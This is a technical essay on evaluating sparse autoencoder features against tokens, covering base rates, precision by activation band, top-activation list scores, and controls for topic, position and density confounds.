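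Some scores are the same in every row. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of token-free positions where the feature doesn't fire, is 95%. The odds ratio λ = ad/(bc) is 361, and Yule's Y, which rescales it as (√λ − 1)/(√λ + 1), is 0.9. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* points out that Y doesn't depend on how common the two events are, whereas pointwise mutual information does. This makes Y useful for comparing a feature's link to a rare token with its link to a common one. But Y doesn't measure precision, which matters most to someone deciding whether to trust that the token is present when the feature fires.

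If the token occurs at one position in 1,000, the feature would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005% to reach 95% precision with the same recall. That is one false firing per 20,000 positions without the token, a thousand times lower than 5%. A false-positive rate such as 5% seems acceptable mainly because people are used to tests for things that are common.

The formula also shows why precision doesn't carry over from one kind of text to another. The "24" feature from the first table has a precision of 67% where "24" occurs once in 1,000 positions. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be about 98% in timetables where "24" occurs once in 50 positions, and about 2% in novels where it occurs once in 100,000. A researcher who knows the base rate in the new text can use the formula to estimate the precision there. But the false-positive rate may change too,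 since timetables contain many other numbers on which the feature might fire, so it's better to measure that rate again where possible.

The same problem affects averages over many features. *SynthSAEBench* reports mean precision and recall, and its artificial features have base firing probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%. At 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, precision would be 99.8% for the most common feature and 32% for the rarest.

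### Explanation scores from balanced samples

Researchers rarely test written explanations at a feature's natural base rate. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would be inactive in most random passages, and the test would mostly consist of predicting that it doesn't fire. So they collect passages where the feature fires, add a similar number where it doesn't, and ask a language model to tell the two apart using only the explanation.

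EleutherAI, a research group that released an open-source library for this kind of test in 2024, drew five passages from each tenth of a feature's activation range, 50 in all, and added 20 random passages in which the feature was silent. It reported balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes. That weighting doesn't reflect real text, where silent passages may outnumber the others by thousands to one.

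The random passages are also too easy. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". With the explanation as the predictor, one that mentions only "stop" has high recall but low precision, because it covers every firing but also predicts many that don't happen. One that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow. Its predictions are right, so it has high precision, but its recall is low because it misses the firings after "won't".

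The test can greatly overstate the precision of a broad explanation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one passage in 200 contains "stop", and that one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't". A random silent passage has less than a 0.5% chance of containing "stop", so in more than nine tests out of ten, none of the 20 silent passages contains it. In those tests, the broad explanation gets all 70 passages right and appears to have 100% precision. In ordinary text, the feature would fire on only one in ten of the passages where the broad explanation predicts it will. The narrow explanation scores worse in the test because it misses every passage with "won't", even though its predictions that the feature will fire are more reliable.

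The broad explanation, that this is a "stop" feature, would be no better as a token label. In the two-by-two table, its precision is perfect because the feature fires only on "stop", but its recall is 10%. The low recall means that the label leaves out something about the context.

EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and that the problem gets worse as features become sparser and more specific. It suggests taking counterexamples from passages that activate similar features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each explanation on up to 50 activating and 50 random silent passages, plus up to 50 silent ones where a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. For the "stop" feature, these last passages could well include "stop" in other contexts, which is where the broad explanation fails. The paper reports AUROC, the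 chance that a random activating passage gets a higher score than a random silent one. Like balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't be read as precision.

The formula above can convert a balanced test's recall and false-positive rate into precision at the real base rate. But 50 silent passages are too few to measure the false-positive rate accurately enough. One mistake in 50 is a rate of 2%, which limits precision to less than 5% when the base rate is one in 1,000. Finding no mistakes in 50 doesn't establish that the rate is much below 2%.

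Bricken and colleagues instead gave each random example a weight of 1 and scaled down the deliberately chosen ones to match how often such activations occur in ordinary text. Their features typically fired on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to examples where the feature did not fire. An explanation could then score well by predicting no activation almost everywhere, which is a defect of the method. Even a small false-positive rate also lowered an explanation's score sharply, but this follows from the base rate, since most of the activations such an explanation predicted would be false positives.

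A formula can also assume equal proportions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares how a feature's activations are distributed under different concepts, such as the 14 categories of a collection of encyclopedia entries. Its separability score runs from 0 to 1, and for those categories it was 0.41 for the model's own neurons and 0.62 and 0.68 for two sparse autoencoders. Unlike a yes-or-no table, the score can detect a feature that fires for two concepts but at clearly different strengths. However, it gives every concept equal weight, and the paper's formula for the probability that an activation came from a given concept assumes that all concepts are equally likely. That may be reasonable for a dataset with categories of similar size. For a token that occurs at one position in 1,000, the assumption would raise the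 1.9% in the earlier example to 95%.

### Four features measured against a rule

The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 is a good example of an association measured against a low base rate. They identified Arabic text with a computed rule rather than by hand. For a piece of text s, the rule takes

log(P(s | Arabic) / P(s))

and counts s as Arabic when the result is above zero, meaning that s is more likely in Arabic text than in text generally. They estimated the probabilities from the blocks of character codes reserved for Arabic script. For a token holding only part of a character, they sampled its occurrences and measured how often it belonged to Arabic.

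Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the feature's firings, which gives a lift of 0.81/0.0013, or about 620, out of a possible maximum of about 770. If the scored text had the same share of Arabic as the training data, then by the odds formula, recall was roughly 3,300 times the false-positive rate. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the feature would have fired on at most about 0.03% of non-Arabic tokens. On the same text, a feature with a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 95% would have only about 2.4% of its firings on Arabic.

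The rise in precision from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for those above 5 corresponds to a rise in lift from about 190 to about 750. A lift of 190 sounds impressive, but three in four of those weak firings were on something other than Arabic. Bricken and colleagues also weighted each firing by its activation:

weighted precision = (sum of activations on Arabic tokens) / (sum of all activations)

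Most of the feature's total activation fell on Arabic text. This weighted measure is useful for assessing the feature's influence on the model, since stronger activations have larger effects on its predictions. For a monitor that raises the same alarm at any activation strength, the unweighted figure is more relevant.

The feature's recall can't be calculated from its precision of 81% and its correlation of 0.74 with the rule's results, because the researchers used raw activations, so the correlation also depends on how much the activation strength varied among Arabic tokens. If the activations and the rule's results had both been yes-or-no lists, those figures would imply a recall of about 68%. The feature did miss some Arabic, including five instances of the prefix meaning "the" in a set of random examples.

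The same method gave correlations of 0.8 for a DNA feature, 0.55 for a Hebrew feature and 0.38 for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and two symbols. The differences partly reflect the quality of the rules.

The DNA rule accepts only strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space. Bricken and colleagues looked at examples where the feature and the rule disagreed, and in all but two, the feature had correctly indicated DNA that the rule rejected. The table counts these cases as false positives, so the feature's true precision is probably higher than the measured value.

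The rule for Hebrew counts spaces and punctuation as non-Hebrew, even within a Hebrew sentence, because other scripts use them too. Some of the feature's strong activations were on these characters. The researchers attribute part of the low correlation to the feature itself, because some fragments of Hebrew characters may activate another feature instead.

The base64 rule has the opposite fault from the DNA rule because it matches too much. It matches strings of permitted characters that would be unusual in ordinary text, including hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F and which a separate feature handles. Bricken and colleagues believe this is the main reason the correlation is only 0.38. Extra matches lower recall without affecting precision much. If half the rule's matches were strings the feature isn't meant to detect, a perfect feature would have a recall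 of 50% and a yes-or-no correlation of only about 0.71.

These figures don't show that the DNA feature is twice as good as the base64 one. The four features also aren't typical, because the researchers chose them for text that simple rules could identify. A low score alone doesn't show whether the feature or the rule is at fault, and the quickest way to find out is to read a few dozen disagreements of each kind. A researcher who then changes the rule should compute the new score on held-out data.

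### Precision by activation band

A single precision figure for the Arabic feature would hide the difference between 25% and 98%. Other studies have also found weak activations harder to explain. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that early work found features especially interpretable in their highest activation range, and EleutherAI found that explanations matched weak activations less well, particularly in smaller dictionaries. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations of transcoder features stayed more accurate at low activations than explanations of sparse autoencoder features. Transcoders learn to reproduce what part of the model computes rather than to copy its activity.

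The most informative way to report a token association is therefore to give the precision for each band of activation, alongside the base rate. This table does so with invented numbers for a "24" feature. The token appears at 1,000 of a million positions, so the base rate is 0.1%.

| Activation | Firings | On "24" | Precision | Lift | Share of all "24"s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 100 | 15% |
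| 1 to 3 | 500 | 250 | 50% | 500 | 25% |
| 3 to 5 | 300 | 270 | 90% | 900 | 27% |
| Above 5 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 980 | 20% |
| All | 2,500 | 866 | 35% | 346 | 87% |

Users of the feature can choose a threshold from the table. A threshold of zero catches 87% of the "24"s, but about two in three activations above it are on other tokens. A threshold of 3 raises precision to 93% and lowers recall to 47%.

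A researcher can set the band boundaries at chosen activation values, as here, or so that each band holds the same number of firings. Bricken and colleagues used evenly spaced intervals for their manual analysis, while EleutherAI used tenths of the activation distribution. The unweighted average of the band precisions equals the overall precision when every band holds the same number of firings. With boundaries at chosen activation values, the weakest band often holds the most firings, so the unweighted average is too high. In the table, it would be 62% instead of 35%. Publishing the counts lets readers check this and calculate a confidence interval for any band with only a few firings.

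## Scores taken from a feature's strongest activations

To measure precision in every activation band, a researcher has to run the model over a large text and record each time the feature fires. Many studies instead score the lists of each feature's strongest activations that Neuronpedia and similar sites publish, which takes almost no work. But these lists cover only the top of the activation range. The invented "24" feature in the last table had a precision of 98% in that range and 35% overall.

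### Three scores and one list

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use two scores, both computed from the 20 strongest entries in a feature's list. If v₁ and v₂ are the largest and second-largest activations,

gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

Lexical purity is the share of entries that hold the most frequent token, ignoring capital letters and leading spaces:

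purity = (entries holding the most frequent token) / (entries in the list)

Ma and colleagues use a third score, token concentration, which takes in weak firings as well. They rank tokens by the feature's mean activation on them and add up the activations on the top 30:

concentration = (sum of activations on the top 30 tokens) / (sum of all activations)

The ten entries below are invented.

| Rank | Token | Activation |
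|---|---|---|
| 1 | " 24" | 9.0 |
| 2 | " 24" | 8.1 |
| 3 | "24" | 7.8 |
| 4 | " 24" | 7.5 |
| 5 | " 24" | 7.2 |
| 6 | " 25" | 6.0 |
| 7 | " 24" | 5.8 |
| 8 | " hours" | 5.2 |
| 9 | " 24" | 5.0 |
| 10 | " midnight" | 4.4 |

Seven of the ten entries are "24", so purity is 0.7. The activations add up to 66.0, of which 50.4 falls on "24" and 6.0 on " 25". Concentration on the top two tokens is therefore 56.4/66.0, or 85%. (On the top 30 it would be 100%, since the list has only four different tokens.)

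The gap ratio is (9.0 − 8.1)/9.0 = 0.10, which looks low for a list made up mostly of one token, because the second entry is also "24". Comparing the strongest "24" with the strongest other token would give (9.0 − 6.0)/9.0 = 0.33. Cho and colleagues describe the gap ratio as a measure of how sharply the top token dominates, but their formula doesn't require the two entries to hold different tokens. One of their features has a purity of 1.00 for forms of "follow" and a gap ratio of 0.40, so both entries being compared are forms of "follow". A feature that fired equally strongly on every "24" would have a gap ratio of zero.

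### A pure list from an imprecise feature

Suppose a feature fires at 5,000 of a million positions. The token "24" occurs 1,000 times, and the feature fires on 400 of those occurrences, including its 20 strongest activations. Purity in the top 20 is 100%, but precision is 8% (400/5,000) and recall is 40% (400/1,000). This could happen if the feature responded weakly to all sorts of times and quantities and strongly to "24" in a few contexts.

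If a feature fires 5,000 times and its 20 strongest activations are all on the token, those 20 alone are compatible with any precision from 0.4% (20/5,000) to 100%. They don't establish recall either. If the token occurs 1,000 times in the text, a monitor with its threshold at the twentieth-strongest activation would raise no false alarms there, but it would catch only 20 of the 1,000 occurrences.

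The way the researcher picked the 20 firings is a bigger problem than their small number. If 20 firings drawn at random from the whole range had all been on "24", the researcher could be 95% confident that precision was above 86%. Reading 20 random firings takes no longer than reading the top 20, though someone has to record all the firings first.

Concentration does better here because it counts the weak firings. If the mean activation is 5 on "24" and 0.8 elsewhere, "24" accounts for 2,000 of a total activation of 5,680, or 35%. That is still well above the 8% precision, because a strong firing counts for more than a weak one.

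### Single-token features in GPT-2 Small

Cho and colleagues used the two list scores to search for features that respond to one word and its variants. Their most detailed results are for GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer OpenAI model from 2019. Its autoencoders have 24,576 features per layer, or 294,912 in total. The researchers kept only features that reached a minimum gap ratio and a minimum purity. In the stricter settings, the top token also had to begin with a space, which excludes fragments from the middle of words. They then checked how often the selected features' automatic labels on Neuronpedia contained the top token.

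| Gap ratio | Purity | Complete word | Features found | Share of one layer's width | Share of all features | Label contains token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | not required | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | not required | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | required | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | required | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% | 81% |

They chose the third setting as their standard. Its complete-word rule accounts for most of the removals, cutting 3,863 of 4,227 features, but agreement with the labels rises only from 61% to 64%. The features it removed must have matched their labels about 61% of the time, almost as often as those it kept. This comparison may favor fragments, because a short string such as "in" appears inside many labels by chance. Either way, the rule mainly narrows the search to whole words and doesn't show that the rejected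 features track their fragments any less closely.

Tightening the thresholds further has a clearer effect. It raises agreement to 81% but reduces the number of features from 364 to 148. About half of the 216 discarded features had labels that contained the token.

The term "single token" is also loose here. The formula for purity merges only tokens that differ in capitalization or leading spaces, but the software also merged words with a common stem. One feature, listed under "Parks", had "parks", "Park", "parking" and "Recreation" among its top activations. A detector rebuilt from the formula alone would give lower purities and probably find fewer features.

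The count also depends on the list of activations used. When Cho and colleagues exported the top activations again and kept the same thresholds, they found 219 features using the top five entries, 171 using seven and 164 using ten. The earlier count of 364 came from the top 20 entries of the original export. They caution that the two exports aren't on a common scale, so the new counts don't correct the old one. But a count that can differ by a factor of two between exports of the same features is only a rough estimate.

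### What 1.48% is a share of

The headline prevalence of 1.48% is 364 features from all twelve layers divided by 24,576, the number of features in one layer. Cho and colleagues disclose this choice, but they also describe prevalence as the fraction of a layer's features that meet the criteria, and 1.48% is not that fraction for any layer. Over all 294,912 features, prevalence is about 0.12%.

An average over the layers hides how concentrated the token features are in the first layer. That layer contains 331 of the 364, which is 1.35% of its features. The other eleven layers contain 33 in total, about one in every 8,200 features. The first layer is therefore the best place to start looking for a token feature in GPT-2 Small with this method.

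The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between models. The paper reports that prevalence falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. But it gives 0.50% for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B alone. A count from the whole model can't be smaller than the count from one of its layers, so the 0.47% and 0.50% figures must use different denominators or detectors. Prevalence may decline with model size, but these figures are weak evidence that it does.

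Wang and colleagues avoided this kind of ambiguity by keeping every feature from their random sample in the denominator, even those for which they found no stable concept.

### Whether a gap ratio of 0.3 is conservative

Cho and colleagues call their standard setting conservative. They compared the gap ratio with a chance model, a Dirichlet distribution that randomly divides a total into 20 shares. The 99th percentile of the gap ratio under this model is 0.77, and they describe their threshold of 0.3 as well below the tail of the chance distribution.

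That is true, but it points the other way. If 1% of chance lists have a gap ratio above 0.77, then more than 1% have one above 0.3, and a conservative threshold would have to be 0.77 or higher. How many more depends on how uneven the random shares tend to be. In the flat version of the distribution, where every division is equally likely, the share of lists with a gap ratio of at least g is the product of

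j / (j + g/(1 − g))

for j from 2 to 20. At g = 0.3, this is about 35%. A more uneven version, with its parameter set to 0.5, reproduces the 99th percentile of 0.77, and about 46% of its lists pass. Even a threshold of 0.4 would let through about 20% of lists in the flat version.

The chance model is doubtful because it treats a feature's top 20 activations as random shares, when they are the largest of perhaps thousands of firings. The largest values in a big sample tend to be proportionally closer together. If a feature fired 10,000 times with exponentially distributed activations, the top two would differ by 30% or more only about 2% of the time. So the threshold may be stricter than the Dirichlet comparison implies, but the paper's argument doesn't establish that.

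Purity gives much better protection against coincidence. Suppose each of the 20 entries were an independent draw from ordinary text, and one token made up 5% of that text. The probability that this token filled at least 12 entries, as a purity of 0.6 requires, would be about two in 100 billion. But real entries aren't independent. If the searched text contains the same notice 20 times, a feature could fire most strongly on the same word each time while responding to something else in the notice. No threshold on the top 20 entries can reveal how the feature behaves the rest of the time it fires. Cho and colleagues report that only 1.48% of features pass the combined criteria, which shows that the criteria are hard to meet but not that they select the right features.

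### Other autoencoders, other gaps

A fixed gap threshold can also miss nearly all the token features in a set of autoencoders. Cho and colleagues ran their detector on two public collections of autoencoders, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Gap ratios reached 0.76 in Gemma Scope but only 0.17 in Llama Scope, so a threshold of 0.3 found almost no token features in Llama Scope. As a result, the measured prevalence of token features was 46 times higher in Gemma 2 9B than in Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute the low ratios to how Llama Scope's developers converted the autoencoders from one activation rule to another after training.

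The ablation tests used a different detector, one that doesn't need activations. It computes the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction and the model's embedding of every token, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The detector then computes the gap ratio on the two highest cosines and keeps a feature if that ratio is in the top 1% for its layer and the highest cosine exceeds 0.2.

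This method found 2,872 features in Llama 3.1 8B (0.27%) and 3,759 in Gemma 2 9B (0.55%), so the difference shrank from 46-fold to twofold. Llama Scope therefore has many candidates that the list scores missed. But the second comparison is no fairer than the first as a measure of prevalence, because a cutoff at the top 1% limits every layer to about the same share. All 2,872 Llama features fired on their token at least once in 4,096 sequences, but this is a very weak test.

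### Concentration on 30 tokens

Ma and colleagues measured concentration on 1,000 texts cut to 64 tokens each, counting only tokens that occurred at least five times. In their 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of features had more than half their activation on 30 tokens. These percentages cover only the 100 features in each combination that best separated reasoning text from other text, so they don't describe autoencoder features in general.

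The share of selected features that passed the halfway mark varied greatly with the text. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, it was 30% on a set of mathematics problems and 73% on general questions with written-out reasoning. Both tests used the same autoencoder but had only 32 of their 100 selected features in common, so the gap reflects the choice of features as well as the text. The share was higher on the general questions in all seven pairings of model and layer.

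The concentration expected by chance depends on how often a feature fires. A feature that fires 25 times on 25 different common tokens has a concentration of 100%, because the score covers up to 30 tokens. The samples contain at most 64,000 positions, so a feature that fires once in 2,000 positions would fire at most about 32 times and score near 100% whatever it responded to. Shuffling the feature's activations among the positions and recomputing the score gives a reference value. Choosing the 30 tokens on one part of the text and measuring their share on held-out data also helps.

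Even an accurate score of 100% doesn't show that a feature tracks a token, because the activation could be spread evenly over 30 unrelated words. Ma and colleagues treated concentrated activation as a sign that features depended on particular words, and tested that dependence separately by inserting the words into other text.

### Labels written from the same examples

Cho and colleagues present agreement with the written labels as evidence independent of the activations. The top token appeared in the label for 64% of the features they detected and 8% of the others. But labellers usually work from the strongest activations too, so if "24" fills most of that list, they will probably write "24", regardless of what else the feature fires on. The invented feature with 8% precision would very likely get a "24" label too.

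The rise from 52% to 81% is expected given this overlap, since purer lists are easier to name after a token. It shows that the detector and the labeller agree on similar lists, which has some use, for instance as a check for bugs in the detector. In another check, Cho and colleagues found that 92% of activation fell on the top token in the detected features, against 34% in the others. They correctly note that a peaked profile follows from the gap criterion and isn't independent evidence.

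Asking a second language model to grade the label doesn't help if it reads the same examples. A prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a study on generating labels, gives a judge the label and a set of activating passages, with marks on the strongest span and any other tokens above a threshold. The judge decides whether the label covers the strongest span in each passage, and is instructed not to reward labels that describe only the topic of the sentence. This can catch a vague label, but not one that also fits thousands of passages where the feature is inactive. Wang and colleagues' method can catch those labels too, because it fixes the explanation first and then tests it on both active and inactive passages.

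The feature's weights also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the list. The token that the decoder direction promotes most was also the top activating token in 89% of the features that Cho and colleagues detected and 12% of the others. Liu and Deng score features from weights alone. They multiply the encoder weights by the token embeddings to find the ten tokens that should activate the feature most, and use the decoder direction to find the ten it promotes most. A feature passes if its ten tokens have similar spellings, their embeddings point in similar directions, and its scores concentrate on a few tokens.

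A language model that judged the features without seeing these results agreed closely with them (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.83). This agreement confirms that the token lists are coherent, but it doesn't measure how often the features fire on those tokens in real text. Weights can therefore support a token label but can't replace precision and recall.

### Using the scores for screening

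List scores are good enough when a researcher needs to cut hundreds of thousands of features down to a few dozen candidates and will then count every firing of each one. The screen should be loose, because the count will rule out false candidates but nobody will look again at a feature the screen missed. For a search for "24" features, it makes sense to keep any feature with "24" in a fair share of its top entries and to ignore the gap ratio, which gives consistent features lower scores and varies between autoencoders.

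The researcher should also run the published examples through the model again, which takes minutes, to check that they still activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that some texts distributed with SAEBench, a public collection of autoencoders and tests, didn't reliably activate the features they were meant to illustrate, probably because the texts had been cut short. The study excluded features that fewer than 90% of their published texts activated, which removed a larger share of features from wider autoencoders.

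Screening will still miss some features that respond to the token. A feature that fires on every "24" but more strongly on "twenty-four" could have no "24" among its 20 strongest activations. Researchers can find such features by collecting a few hundred occurrences of "24" and listing the features that fire on most of them.

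## Common tokens, shared topics and other false explanations

A feature can pass screening and a full count of its firings and still get its score for reasons other than the token. The token may be so common that almost any feature would appear to track it. Or the feature and the token may both correlate with something else, such as the subject of the text or the start of a sentence. A researcher can test most of these explanations by recomputing the score with a suitable comparison.

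### Common tokens

Scores for windows and documents are the most vulnerable to chance. If a token fills a share p of the text and its occurrences are independent, a window of n tokens contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of the text | 16-token window | 64-token window | 256-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 12% | 40% |
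| 0.02% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5% |

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text, and 96% of the 64-token windows in which a feature fires contain "the". A feature that fires at random would get about the same result, so the 96% is not evidence that the feature tracks "the". If a token makes up only 0.2% of the text, about 12% of windows would contain it by chance, so the same 96% would be strong evidence that the feature tracks it.

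Frequent firing makes the problem worse. A feature that fires at random on one position in ten will fire in 99.9% of 64-token windows. It has a precision of 96%, a recall of 99.9% and an F1 of 0.98 when scored against "the", even though it has no association with that token. Its lift is 1 and its Matthews correlation is 0, so either score is enough to detect the problem.

The formula is only a guide, because real tokens cluster. A timetable may contain "24" six times, and packing the same number of occurrences into fewer windows lowers the chance rate. Counting the windows that contain the token is easy and doesn't require assuming that occurrences are independent.

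A coarse unit of text can also hide a real association. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicts the full stop that follows. This feature should be strongly associated with full stops when scored against the next token. The association would look like chance over 64-token windows, because nearly all of them contain a full stop.

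### Pairing activations with another text

The most useful general control is to pair each example's activation record with another example's reference text and recompute the score. Repeating this a few hundred times with different pairings shows the range of scores that chance produces. For example, suppose a feature fires in 500 windows, 480 of which contain "the" and 300 of which contain "24". If the shuffled pairings give about 480 matches for "the" and 60 for "24", chance explains the link to "the" but not the link to "24". Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a control of this kind when they searched for solutions taken from other problems.

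Swapping whole texts preserves how often the feature fires, how often the token occurs and how much each clusters. Shuffling individual positions would destroy the clustering, so the shuffled scores would vary too little and ordinary coincidences would look significant.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the same idea to labelled groups of examples. The largest difference in mean activation between two groups, across all features, was 31.55. Over 200 random reshuffles of the labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. This rules out only chance, since any systematic difference between the groups could have produced the gap. The paper used the raw difference because dividing by the feature's standard deviation made the score larger under random labels than under the real ones. Checking a score on shuffled data before relying on it can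 reveal this kind of problem.

When the score compares activations and tokens position by position, pairing one text's activations with another text's tokens keeps the positions aligned. For example, the activation at the seventh position is compared with the seventh token of the other text. If precision after this shuffle is still well above the token's base rate, position or layout accounts for at least part of the association.

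### Shared topics and neighboring words

A feature that responds to a topic will appear to track every token common in that topic. In this invented example, a feature fires in most timetables and few recipes, but within each type of document its firing is unrelated to whether "24" appears.

| | Timetables | Recipes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Contain "24" | 600 | 50 | 650 |
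| Feature fires | 800 | 20 | 820 |
| Feature fires and "24" is present | 480 | 1 | 481 |
| Precision | 60% | 5% | 59% |
| Base rate | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |

Over the whole collection, precision is 59%, nearly twice the base rate. An ordinary shuffle would give about 32.5%, so the association would pass this test. But within timetables and within recipes, precision equals the base rate, so there is no association. A control that shuffles timetables only with timetables and recipes only with recipes gives a precision of 59%, the same as the real pairing.

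The result depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics. A "timetables" topic may still mix departure boards with fare tables, and if the departure boards contained more "24"s, a feature for departure boards would pass the test. But if a topic is so narrow that every document in it contains "24", the researcher has no documents without "24" to compare them with. Comparing passages within the same document is often a good compromise, provided the researcher repeats it over many documents.

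Neighboring words cause a more local version of the problem. A feature that fires on "24" in "open 24 hours" may depend on "open". To check, the researcher can count how often the feature fires on "24" without "open" nearby and on other numbers after "open". The researcher can also test matched tokens such as "18" and "36", which are numbers that can appear in the same places. If the feature scores as well on them as on "24", it follows numbers in opening hours. The matched tokens should have roughly the same base rate as "24", because several of the usual scores depend on base rate.

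Repetition is an easily overlooked explanation for a feature's activity. *Tokenized SAEs* lists a feature that activates only when the current token has appeared earlier in the text. On timetables that repeat "24" many times, such a feature could look like a "24" feature that misses a few occurrences. Scoring the first "24" in each text separately from later ones would show that the feature depends on repetition.

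### Position and formatting

Some tokens occur almost only in one kind of position, such as the start of a sentence. Suppose that sentences average 20 tokens, that 12% of them begin with "The", and that the capitalized form occurs nowhere else. A feature that fires at the start of every sentence would then have perfect recall for "The". Its precision would be 12% against a base rate of 0.6%, a lift of 20. If the researcher scores only the first token of each sentence, the base rate rises to 12% and the lift falls to 1.

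Some features track position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. For each feature, they measured how far the model's internal vector pointed along the feature's decoder direction at each position in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They then computed the rank correlation between this value and the distance from the last full stop, from the last line break and from the beginning of the text. They counted a feature as tracking position if at least one of these correlations was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Features for position in the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while features for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model.

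Researchers can match tokens on the same three distances. For each "24", they pick another token at a similar distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text, then compare how often the feature fires on the "24"s and on the matched tokens. But full stops and line breaks are only rough markers. When Sun and colleagues added line breaks purely as formatting, the paragraph features did not respond to them, so these features seem to track real paragraph breaks. Matching on line breaks alone would therefore remove only part of the effect of position.

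Formatting effects can also come from the tokenizer. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 text that fires mainly on single digits and makes digits much less likely as the next token than related features do. They believe this is because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. A next-token score would link this feature to letters, but the link comes from how the tokenizer splits the text.

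### Features that fire very often

A feature that fires on 30% of positions would have a recall of about 30% for any token by chance. A recall of 45% for "24" could mean very little, because features that fire this often tend to fire more on broad classes of words. In early layers, Sun and colleagues could predict the firing of many dense features fairly well from whether the token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, with an AUROC of about 0.8. The fairest comparison is with other features from the same layer that fire about equally often. If many of them also reach 45% on "24", the feature has no special connection to that token.

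Dense features often come in pairs whose encoder and decoder weights point in nearly opposite directions, so one tends to fire where the other doesn't. In layer 2, one member of such a pair fires on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other fires on proper nouns and words such as "the", "in" and "a". A researcher might easily label the second a "the" feature. Its partner would score unusually badly on "the" and make the labeled feature look better by contrast. The comparison set should therefore exclude the partner.

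Dense features can also mislead someone who studies a single document. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found features that seemed to correspond to a different idea in each text. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activity towards one member of a pair and asked a language model judge which member's examples the output resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge couldn't tell in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but couldn't tell in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers don't rule out that the features have a general meaning that is hard to recognize, but either way, a label based on one document would probably fail on another.

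When Sun and colleagues removed the directions that dense features covered and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, far fewer dense features appeared. This suggests that dense features reflect something in the model, so discarding them all would go too far. But the researchers explained fewer than half of them, so a token label on a dense feature needs more support than one on a sparse feature.

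*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected 150 features from each of four layers in two small Pythia models, choosing those whose firing most increased the frequency of some next token over its base rate. It matched each one with up to three controls from the same layer that had similar firing rates and activation sizes but different top tokens. It then removed the contribution of each selected feature and control on separate text, and checked whether predictions of the selected feature's token worsened significantly more than predictions elsewhere. They did for 45% of the 405 selected features with enough data, but for only 0.5% of the controls.

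Firing rate and activation size therefore don't explain the effect. But the controls were weak, because the researchers chose them for their links to other tokens. Features linked to similar tokens, such as other numbers, would be stronger controls. The 55% failure rate also doesn't mean that the associations that failed the test were false. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of directions constructed to affect a particular token, and 40% of the selected features passed. In the larger model, removing these constructed directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

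### Properties of the answer

When the examples are a model's answers, good and bad ones usually differ in form as well as quality. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* trained an autoencoder on the activity that 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers produced in Llama 3.1 8B. The rewards came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. A selected set of features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.005 for all 16,384 features together. This separation alone doesn't show that the selected features detect good reasoning, because they could be tracking differences in form.

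The controls suggested that high-reward and low-reward answers differed in whether they were complete. Of the high-reward answers, 99% put a final result in a box and 100% closed the reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward answers. The high-reward answers were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A classifier given only the length and whether the answer had a box and a closed reasoning section reached an AUROC of 0.70. One given the words and short phrases of the text reached about 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out data. The phrases most typical of high-reward answers included "boxed", "final answer" and "therefore".

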